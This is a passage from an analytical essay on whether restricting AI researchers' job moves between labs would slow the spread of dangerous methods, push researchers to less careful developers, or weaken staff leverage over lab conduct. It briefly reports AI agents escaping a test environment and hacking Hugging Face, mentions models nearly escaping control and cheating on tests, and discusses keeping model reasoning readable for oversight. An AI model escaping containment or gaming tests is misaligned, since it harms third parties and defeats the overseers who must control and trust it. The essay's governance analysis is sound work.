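- Shared suppliers, such as chip makers, cloud companies and data contractors, see how several labs work. Equipment makers taught Samsung advanced manufacturing in the 1980s because they wanted a customer who would prove that their new machines worked.

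Researchers also talk at parties. And a rival may rediscover a method by itself, sometimes after learning only that it is possible.

### How much time a restraint could buy

An example with invented numbers shows why these other channels matter. Suppose job moves alone would pass a method to a rival in 6 months on average, and all other channels together would do so in 4. Suppose also that the channels are independent and that each has the same chance of passing on the method every month until it does so. Their monthly rates then add, so the expected lag is 1/(1/6 + 1/4), or 2.4 months. Halving the number of moves raises the lag to 3 months. Ending moves altogether raises it to 4, because the other channels still work.

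A 31% fall in moves, like the one Reinmuth and Rockall found, would lengthen the lag by ten days, to about 2.7 months.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is an imperfect check on these numbers, because it shows how fast abilities spread, which may be quite different from how fast methods do. Analysts can measure the lag by counting the months until an open model matches a closed one's benchmark scores. But a developer can match a score by distillation or with a different method, and it can fall behind for lack of chips even when it knows the method.

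Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show what a restraint could achieve. The table again uses invented numbers, and the lag before any restraint is 2.4 months in every row.

| Average months by moves alone | Average months by other channels alone | Lag now | Lag with half the moves | Lag with no moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.4 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3 |

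A hiring restraint is therefore worth far more to labs that have already closed the other channels. In the example with 6 months for moves and 4 for the other channels, suppose better security and less publication slowed the other channels to 12 months. The lag would rise from 2.4 months to 4, as much as if the labs had ended all moves, without restricting anyone's freedom to change jobs. Ending moves after that would raise the lag from 4 months to 12. A policymaker who wants to slow diffusion has good reason to start with security.

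The independence assumption is the weakest part of the example. Samsung's recruits helped it use designs it had licensed, so fewer moves might also make papers and stolen code less useful to a rival. But a lab that cannot hire may try harder to copy or steal. The example also covers a method's spread to only one rival. If that rival publishes the method or releases it in an open model, everyone else gets it soon afterwards.

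### Whether slower spread would be safer

The argument for slowing the spread of dangerous methods is strongest when a lead gives a careful developer time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that an American lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for that work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Aschenbrenner thought protecting algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times the computing power. To protect them, he called for intense vetting, constant monitoring, strict limits on who knows what, and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".

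He accepted that such measures would slow the labs down. He thought a country that kept its secrets and advanced at 90% of the speed would be better off than one that lost them all, but that no single lab would want to slow down while its rivals did not. He also thought the secrets could be protected. Trading firms keep theirs, even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage, and only dozens of people at a lab may need the key details of a given breakthrough. If he is right, a restraint could cover a few dozen people per breakthrough and leave most of the lab's staff free to move.

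But Aschenbrenner worried mainly about the Chinese government, and a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic does not bring methods to that government. Such a move adds to the risk he described mainly by giving spies one more lab to steal from. Limits on moves to foreign developers would address his worry more directly than limits on moves between American ones. A longer lead also helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and labs may race harder for a lead that lasts. In Gan's model, there was no race when labs shared every capability finding.

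The opposing argument is that researchers who change labs bring safety knowledge with them as well as dangerous methods. Someone who has spent a year learning why a model cheats on its tests will be useful at any lab that trains a similar one. The two kinds of knowledge often overlap, since a method for making a model reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

A restraint would probably slow the spread of some safety knowledge more than others. Labs can publish many safety techniques without losing much. If publication alone would spread such a technique in a month on average, and moves alone in six, ending moves would raise the expected lag only from 26 days to 30.

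Warnings about failures are different, because a lab whose safeguard broke, or whose model nearly escaped its control, may keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits. Other labs might then first hear of the failure from someone they hire. So restraint could most slow the spread of the safety knowledge that labs are least willing to publish. This objection to restraint would be weaker if labs had to report serious failures to one another or to a regulator.

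### Secrecy about capabilities and silence about conduct

In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant asked whether the ideal would be for one company to hire every capable AI researcher, bind them all with secrecy and non-compete contracts, and then close every department except legal. Another participant later accepted contracts that stop people from spreading capability insights, but rejected contracts that stop them from criticising AI companies, especially contracts sprung on them.

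Secrecy about capabilities keeps others from learning how to build a more powerful model. A company can also keep quiet about its conduct, for example that it skipped a test, ignored a warning or misled the public. Disclosing this would give rivals little technical help, but regulators and customers could use the information to hold the company to account.

A ban on changing jobs keeps a researcher out of a rival lab whether she would bring a dangerous method or a warning, and it does not stop her from describing the method to a friend there. A confidentiality agreement can cover capability secrets while leaving her free to discuss the company's behaviour, and the company can go to court to protect its trade secrets. But such an agreement cannot stop her from using tacit skill, because she can do so without disclosing anything. The case for blocking a move is therefore strongest when a researcher's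 skill would itself be dangerous in the wrong lab and her old employer has closed the easier ways for its methods to leak.

Some disclosures would reveal both a safety failure and a dangerous method. Suppose a researcher believes that her lab released a model despite a test showing that it could help someone design a pathogen. To prove it, she may have to explain what the model did and how the testers got it to do so. A contract could let her tell a regulator everything but tell the public only that the lab released the model after such a test.

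Under Aschenbrenner's security plan, each person would see only a small part of the work. Fewer people could then tell when the lab was cutting corners on safety, and those who did notice would find it harder to leave.

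## Whether blocked researchers would go to less careful developers

A hiring restraint can keep a researcher out of one lab without keeping her in her current job. If she still wants to leave, she may join a developer that the restraint does not cover. Such a move is called displacement if she makes it because the restraint blocked her from joining a covered developer. Displacement makes a restraint less useful for safety if the uncovered developers are less careful by some stated measure.

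### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

Suppose a restraint blocks moves between careful labs, and a share *d* of the blocked researchers go to less careful developers instead, where each does harm *h*. The rest stay at their current labs, and each stay has a safety benefit *b*, for instance because a dangerous method spreads more slowly. The average effect per blocked researcher is (1 − *d*)*b* − *dh*, so the restraint helps only if *d* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*).

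If blocking a researcher has a benefit of 1 when they don't go to a less careful developer and a harm of 3 when they do (both values are invented), the restraint does more harm than good once more than 25% of blocked researchers go. If it blocks 100 researchers and 20 of them go, the total benefit is 80 and the total harm is 60. If 30 go, the benefit is 70 and the harm is 90. The threshold would be 50% if the benefit and harm per researcher were equal, and 10% if the harm were nine times the benefit.

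Researchers could measure *d*, at least roughly, by comparing where people go after leaving labs under a restraint with where they go after leaving similar labs without one. They would have to subtract the people who would have joined a less careful developer anyway.

Nobody can observe *b* or *h* directly, because both are changes in the chance of disasters that have mostly never happened. If fewer moves make a lead last longer and labs race harder for it, *b* could be negative, and the restraint would do harm even if nobody was displaced.

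The harm depends on how careless the new employer is, how close it is to the frontier and how much the recruit adds. A careless developer far behind the leaders may do little damage with one more good researcher. But the semiconductor studies found that firms learned more from recruits whose expertise was far from their own, so a new developer might gain more from her than another leading lab would. She might also bring better testing habits, which would reduce the harm.

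The length of the restraint also matters. A researcher will probably wait three months for the job she wants, but a permanent bar gives her more reason to look elsewhere.

### How developers differ in care

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute counted an A as 4 points and an F as 0, averaged the grades within each domain, and averaged the six results for an overall score.

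| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
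| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Risk assessment covers tests of a company's models, whether by the company or by outsiders. Safety frameworks are published plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Existential safety covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no developer scored above a D+ in this category.

The gaps among the top three developers are small. Google DeepMind scores about a quarter of a point below OpenAI, so a researcher who moves there from OpenAI has hardly gone to a careless developer. If she goes to xAI instead, her new employer scores 1.6 points below OpenAI.

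The leading developers differ less clearly in their readiness to delay, which matters a lot in a race. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

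The index depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also rarely publish details of how they protect their models from theft, so the institute cannot judge how well they do it, and the index leaves out much of this aspect of care. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

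A developer can therefore lose points for being secretive as well as careless. One indicator is whether the company completed the institute's own survey, and the four that did not are all among the bottom five. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which counts for as much as existential safety in the overall score. But recalculating the scores from the letter grades without that domain changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

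The panel's judgment is harder to check because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's D+ reflects general agreement or an average of a B and an F. The grades also don't measure the size of *h*. Mistral's score is a quarter of Meta's, but that does not mean a researcher who joins Mistral does four times as much harm as one who joins Meta.

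### Which way researchers move now

If researchers already tend to move toward more careful labs, a restraint that stops them has a further drawback. The best-known figures on these moves come from SignalFire, the venture capital firm that also published the retention rates. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

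Such ratios can exaggerate how much people prefer the smaller lab, because it has fewer people to lose. If one lab has 4,000 staff and another has 1,000, and 2% of each lab's staff move to the other every year, 80 people go to the small lab and 20 go to the large one. That is a ratio of 4 to 1, even though staff at both labs are equally likely to switch. If SignalFire counted people without adjusting for company size, some of Anthropic's advantage in 2025 would have come from its smaller size.

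In the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to newer Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan. Anthropic and OpenAI, which together took 39%, score higher than DeepMind on the safety index, while Meta scores lower.

For this group, free movement produces only a modest gain in care. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind on the index is much smaller than DeepMind's lead over Meta. Averaged over everyone who went to one of the three, the new employer scored less than a tenth of a point higher than DeepMind.

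The picture is also mixed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. According to Zeki, the main beneficiaries were Anthropic, which has the highest score on the index, and Mistral, which has the lowest. These are shares of all hiring, so they do not show how many people left DeepMind for Mistral, but they suggest that Mistral is a growing local alternative for researchers in Paris or London who cannot join a leading American lab.

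### Pay, shares or safety

Some researchers have moved because of safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. But these prominent departures are a poor guide to why hundreds of less famous engineers change jobs.

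SignalFire gave several other reasons for Anthropic's success in hiring, including the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and clear career paths. Anthropic's models were also popular with software developers, and engineers may like to work on a product they use themselves. The DeepMind staff who told Nolan about low morale and rivals' pay and shares also mentioned frustration with Google's place in the race, but they did not give safety as a reason.

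Meta's hiring casts doubt on the idea that researchers mainly move to safer labs. More of the researchers who left DeepMind went to Meta than to OpenAI, although Meta scores almost a point lower on the index. Generous pay can evidently draw researchers to a less careful lab. Offers of shares could also have drawn people to OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever they thought of either company's safety record.

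Anthropic's planned listing in November 2026 should help to show whether recruits join for the shares or for the lab's reputation. People who join after the listing will get shares at the market price, so they will be less likely to make the enormous gains that earlier recruits made. If hiring from OpenAI and DeepMind then falls sharply while pay stays about the same, shares were probably a large part of why people joined. If hiring doesn't fall sharply, and especially if safety researchers keep coming, the lab's reputation matters more.

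Whatever the motive, the effect on safety depends on whether a lab's reputation for being careful is deserved. Anthropic leads the index, but the reviewers urged it to restore its earlier commitment to pause and criticised its "questionable military engagements". A lab that attracts people by claiming to be careful has an incentive to keep making the claim, and some incentive to live up to it, since its staff are well placed to notice if it doesn't.

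### Inventors who left Michigan

Economists have measured displacement in other fields. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) studied what happened after Michigan made non-competes enforceable. The state had prohibited them since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban while reorganising antitrust law, apparently without meaning to change the rules on employment. Many firms had probably kept non-competes in their contracts anyway and could suddenly enforce them.

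The researchers used patents from 1975 to 1996 to follow inventors who were active before the change. They recorded a move when an inventor's next patent listed a different employer in a different state. They compared Michigan inventors' moves to states that did not enforce non-competes with similar moves by matched inventors who lived in such states, including California.

Before 1985, 0.24% of patents by Michigan inventors indicated such a move, and afterwards 0.32% did. In the comparison states, the rate fell from 0.20% to 0.13%, so the risk of leaving doubled in Michigan relative to those states. About half of the proportional change came from the fall in the comparison states, mostly in California and Connecticut, but the effect remained when Marx and colleagues excluded those two.

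Several checks suggest that the law was responsible. Michigan inventors became less likely to move to states that enforced non-competes, so there was no general exodus. The researchers also found no significant increase when they repeated the analysis as if the law had changed in Ohio, or a year earlier or later. Transfers between states within the same firm, which non-competes do not affect, did not rise either.

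However, only about 0.2% of the 23,351 patents in the matched sample, or roughly 50, indicate a move. With so few moves, the size of the effect is uncertain, and some regressions give much larger estimates than the simple comparison does.

The inventors who left were often the ones an employer would most want to keep. Among those with above-median citations to their earlier patents, the risk of leaving rose by 187% relative to the comparison states, compared with 46% among the rest. The gap was even wider between inventors with many past collaborators and those with few. The regression estimates for these groups overlap, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive. If the difference holds for AI, displaced researchers would do more harm than average ones. In the earlier illustration, doubling *h* from 3 to 6 would lower the threshold from 25% to 14%.

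The Michigan figures are not enough to calculate *d*, because *d* also depends on how many moves the law blocked. Michigan had about 15 extra moves per 10,000 patents compared with the other states. To illustrate with invented numbers, *d* would be 25% if the law blocked 60 moves per 10,000 patents and 5% if it blocked 300.

Michigan's inventors were also moving toward states with freer labour markets, and the study did not look at whether their new employers were careful. A similar pattern in AI could even make development safer. Nolan reported that Google DeepMind uses non-competes of six to twelve months for some researchers. If these push London staff toward California, where courts may refuse to enforce such clauses, some will join labs with higher safety scores. Comparing where DeepMind's London and California staff went, before and after the company tightened its contracts, would help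 estimate displacement in AI.

### When employers move the work

Employers can also cause displacement. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that multinational firms responded to limits on the American H-1B visa for skilled workers by hiring more people abroad. Some workers kept out of the United States could therefore still work for American companies.

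In that case the work stayed inside the same firm, which presumably had much the same standards abroad. If only one country restrained AI hiring, labs might similarly open offices elsewhere to recruit the people they wanted. The know-how would still spread, and the new offices might be harder for regulators to inspect. A lab that wants a particular researcher may find it easier to move the job than to give up. Marx and colleagues quote an engineer whose old employer in New York threatened to enforce a non-compete, so his new employer moved his offer from its New York office to its California office, where he ended up working.

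### Movement between the United States and China

Losing blocked researchers to foreign developers could do more harm, because the restraint and the regulators behind it may not reach those developers. Some researchers have left American labs for Chinese companies, although Chinese developers mostly recruit from a separate pool of talent. If a pact kept a Chinese citizen out of other American labs, that researcher might go home, and the three Chinese developers on the safety index all score below 1 point.

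Those low scores partly reflect limited disclosure. Only Z.ai answered the survey, and none of the three has published a full safety framework. The Future of Life Institute explained Chinese regulation to its reviewers so that they would not judge these companies by American habits of voluntary publication. The reviewers still thought leaving safety to the government was too passive for companies building very advanced AI.

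China has begun to limit movement in the other direction. Earlier in 2026, it started requiring top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. According to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (September 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

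These limits aim to keep know-how in China, and they could make AI development either safer or less safe. They make it harder for American labs to learn Chinese methods. They also make it harder for researchers at developers with low safety scores to join more careful ones. And they may lead some engineers with global ambitions to go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Any foreseeable restraint gives people a similar reason to leave early.

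The United States has a narrower rule, which since October 2022 has required US persons, including citizens and permanent residents, to get a licence before they help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. The rule deals with chipmaking, so it would not by itself stop a researcher from joining a Chinese company to train models. A similar rule for AI research would apply to American citizens wherever they lived, but it could stop applying to foreign researchers on temporary visas once they went home, and they may be the most likely to leave.

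### If the restraint covered everyone

A supporter of restraint could reply that displacement is a problem only for partial restraints. If every serious developer joined, blocked researchers could not go to a less careful developer. In the formula, *d* would be zero, and the restraint would help whenever *b* was positive.

Such coverage would be hard to achieve. Of the people who left DeepMind, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI and 40% went elsewhere. Some of that 40% may have left AI altogether, so the figure is not an estimate of *d*, but it suggests that a pact among the four companies would leave researchers many other places to work. Microsoft is hiring aggressively, and ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI are gaining ground in Asia. Several governments would have to cooperate to cover all of these companies, and rivals might not keep to a pact even if they all signed it.

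New developers also keep appearing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop. A pact signed a month earlier would not have named it. Nolan quoted Zeki's founder as saying that an unusually large number of people leaving DeepMind were setting up companies and bringing friends with them. To stop researchers from leaving for new companies, a restraint would have to bind the researchers as well as existing companies, or cover any new company that reached a certain size. Public research jobs could give some people another option.

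Full coverage would also keep people at careless developers. A researcher at xAI who wanted to work somewhere with better testing could no longer go to Anthropic or OpenAI. The formula leaves out this harm because it counts every blocked move as equally beneficial.

Another example shows how much harm could come from blocking moves to more careful labs. Suppose that every blocked move brings a benefit of 1 by slowing diffusion, that a move to a less careful lab does harm of 3, and that a move to a more careful lab prevents harm of 3. These values are invented, but the share of moves in each direction can be taken from people who left DeepMind. Of those who joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, 65% went to a higher-scoring lab and 35% to a lower-scoring one. Blocking 100 such moves would gain 100 from slower diffusion and 105 from stopping harmful moves, but lose 195 from stopping helpful ones,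 for a net gain of only 10. If the moves instead followed the 8-to-1 ratio between Anthropic and OpenAI, blocking 100 of them would give a net loss of more than 130.

The illustration probably makes free movement look better than it is, because it gives a small step up from DeepMind to OpenAI the same weight as a larger step down from DeepMind to Meta. But it shows that removing every outside option does not guarantee a benefit.

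A restraint could avoid much of this drawback by exempting moves to more careful developers. A DeepMind researcher could then go to Anthropic immediately but would have to wait before joining Meta. Meta would have little reason to agree, because it would lose staff to its rivals and find it harder to replace them. Someone would also have to decide which developers were more careful. Because that decision would be worth a lot of money to the labs, they would have a strong incentive to improve whatever the grader could see. Even the best available index already has to rely on many of the labs' claims without verifying them.

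## Whether restraint would weaken researchers' threat to quit over a lab's conduct

Researchers who find it hard to leave a lab may also find it hard to change how it behaves. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company, a political party or a school can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could go elsewhere.

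Hirschman also thought that exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and tend to be the best at complaining. He suggested that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers most likely to complain had switched. So although a hiring restraint could make each complaint less threatening to a lab, it could also keep more of the people who complain from leaving.

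### When a lab gives in

Suppose some researchers ask their lab to delay a release. The delay would cost the lab *C*. Refusing would increase their probability of leaving by *p*, and their departure would cost the lab *L*. The lab does better by giving in if *C* is less than *pL*.

In an example with invented numbers, the lab would lose 100 from the departure and 30 from the delay. If *p* is 0.5, refusing has an expected loss of 50, so the lab gives in. If a hiring restraint cuts *p* to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 20 and the lab refuses. The lab gives in whenever *p* is above 0.3, so a weaker restraint that lowered *p* to 0.35 would not change its decision. Even with *p* at 0.2, the lab would grant a request if doing so meant losing only 10.

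A restraint can also reduce *L*, because a lab's loss when a researcher leaves includes the help she gives a rival. Suppose that help makes up half of the 100. If a restraint keeps her out of rival labs, the lab loses only 50 when she leaves. Even if she is as willing to quit as before, the expected loss from refusing falls to 25, so the lab refuses. A restraint can therefore weaken the threat from people who would quit on principle with no job lined up.

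A no-poach agreement would usually weaken researchers' threat to quit more than a few months of paid garden leave would. A no-poach agreement would also reduce recruits' influence. Someone with an offer from a lab can ask about its safety staffing or its policy on outside audits before accepting, and the lab has a reason to give a good answer. The strongest candidates often already work at another lab, so such an agreement would prevent many of these conversations.

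The formula leaves out the possibility that a lab will offer money instead of changing its conduct. If a pay rise costing 20 would keep the same researchers, the lab in the illustration would pay it and release the model on schedule. The threat to quit changes a lab's conduct only when the researchers won't accept money in place of the change they want.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The largest threat to quit came in November 2023, after the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring him back and resign. They warned they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which they said had assured them of jobs. Altman returned within a week, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left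 the board.

Microsoft's job offer clearly mattered, because nearly the whole company could move together, keep its teams and go on working with Altman. Staff also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been planning a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed beforehand not to hire each other's staff, the threat in the letter would have been much weaker.

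This case is also the best reason to doubt that exit leverage makes labs safer. The non-profit's board existed to overrule the company's commercial interests when necessary, and the staff defeated it in five days. The directors did not publicly accuse Altman of a specific safety failure, so his return was not necessarily bad for safety. But employees who can leave together can overturn a decision made for safety reasons as easily as one that disregards safety. A hiring restraint would have strengthened the board, which might be the more careful side in another dispute.

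In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over doubts about how OpenAI would handle very advanced AI, had refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

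Outside jobs had little direct effect here, since the people who had signed the agreements had already left. But current staff held the same kind of shares and could see how the company might treat them when they left. OpenAI also gave up little by conceding, because by its own account it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The agreements show that an employer can weaken the threat to quit without stopping anyone from changing jobs, because a researcher who resigns but cannot explain why tells her colleagues and any regulator very little.

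### Two letters in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" supporting those limits. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk anyway, and OpenAI got a contract. OpenAI's leaders criticised the label, but people still dispute whether the contract preserves the limits.

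The signatories could easily have found other jobs, but that gave them no power over the government, which loses nothing directly when a researcher leaves Google. The government could also punish a lab that sided with its staff, so a lab had a lot to lose by making the concession. Google's employees had more success in 2018, when the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of them protested and some resigned. That decision lost Google some business, but it did not require the company to defy an angry government.

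The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier," came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter, which called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who coined the term "pacing," put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

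If her guess is right, the labs had about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, most of whom had not signed. Still, losing even a fraction of the signers would hurt the labs. But the signers asked the American government to act and did not say they would leave if nothing happened. In September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both endorsed pacing. It's hard to know how much the letter contributed to this, because another event had just drawn far more attention.

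### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives." In interviews he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

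Other researchers had quit with public warnings. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some safety staff had left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February. This time, important people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, which *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) described as new. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, also replied in support, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

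Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This was a much smaller concession than the ban Coxon had suggested. The announcement also came soon after METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, had published its findings about the Hugging Face attack. With lawmakers already paying attention, the labs might have made the same promise even if Coxon had stayed.

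Coxon's influence came from his inside knowledge and his freedom to talk about it, not from using another job as leverage. He objected to both of the labs he knew and had already decided to go. A non-compete would therefore probably have changed little, while a promise not to criticise Anthropic could have silenced him. His departure also seems to have made it easier for people inside to speak. This is the opposite of what happened on Hirschman's railways and weakens the argument that letting critics leave reduces criticism inside a lab.

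### OpenAI's politics

In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described researchers' influence on OpenAI's political choices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company had also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill for independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers.

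Curi attributed this influence to the scarcity of top researchers and the bidding for them in 2025. An investor in OpenAI said that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain such researchers. This is close to the bargaining argument, and the investor stands to profit if OpenAI succeeds.

OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said staff debate these questions a lot, but the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and wanted to shape some regulation they expected anyway. Employees who say they changed company policy may overestimate their part.

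All of these explanations could be partly true. Policies that researchers disliked but the public ignored could help separate them. If OpenAI changed those too, pressure from staff would be the more likely cause. It would also help to know whether anyone had threatened to leave, or had an offer from another lab when they objected. Without that information, the case shows that OpenAI's leaders listened to researchers who were hard to replace, but not that they would have stopped listening under a hiring restraint.

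OpenAI gave up little by keeping $25 million and supporting two state bills, compared with what it would lose from a long delay in training its best models. Some researchers want such a delay. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the matter said that researchers and executives at leading labs were divided over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Even researchers who are completely free to leave may not be able to threaten a loss large enough to make a lab agree to a long delay.

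### Three dismissals

OpenAI also showed it would part with scarce researchers when it dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni had been urging labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Today's reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps, which helps investigators work out why a model misbehaved. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the company then made him METR's main technical contact.

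OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an app the company had not approved. Korbak said this was ordinary security practice. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had earlier asked it to remove her access and reported opening one message by mistake. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

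Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI said its investigation had found more than the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI did not say what else it had found. The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation, and Balesni called the stated reason a pretext. Outsiders can't tell who is right without evidence that OpenAI has not published.

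If OpenAI is right, the case shows only that being hard to replace does not excuse a serious breach of secrecy. If the researchers are right, the company was willing to lose three well-known safety researchers to get rid of people who were putting pressure on it. Either way, OpenAI preferred to lose the researchers rather than keep them, so they could not have gained much by threatening to leave.

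The researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it agreed, but Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would say it supported these requests whether or not it meant to honour them, and suggested watching whether it writes clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

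A hiring restraint could make dismissal much more frightening. If the other labs have agreed not to hire her, a researcher who speaks up may risk her career in frontier AI, rather than the few weeks without a job she could otherwise expect. Non-profits are an alternative, and METR has since hired Greenblatt, but non-profits can rarely match a lab's pay. Exempting dismissed employees from the restraint would remove this problem without encouraging anyone to quit.

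### Who can afford to threaten

*L*, the loss to a lab when someone quits, is usually largest for people who make models more capable, and some of them want to go faster. A lab that delays a release to satisfy its safety team may lose engineers who would rather work at a lab that releases models sooner.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to delay a model's release. To use invented numbers, the safety team has a 50% chance of leaving if the lab refuses the delay, which would be a loss of 20, and the capabilities team has a 20% chance of leaving if the lab accepts it, which would be a loss of 100. The expected losses are 10 and 20, so the lab releases the model on time, even though the safety team is much more likely to leave. A restraint that halved both probabilities would also halve the gap between the expected losses. The decision would then depend more on customers, regulators and the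 managers' own judgment, and the effect on safety would depend on whether these favored delay or release.

Coxon showed that not all capabilities researchers want speed. But he and the people who signed the letters chose to speak, and nobody knows how typical they are. A confidential survey could compare which decisions would make capabilities staff and safety staff leave. If most capabilities staff would leave over delays and few over recklessness, the threat to quit would be a poor safeguard.

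### When concerned people leave

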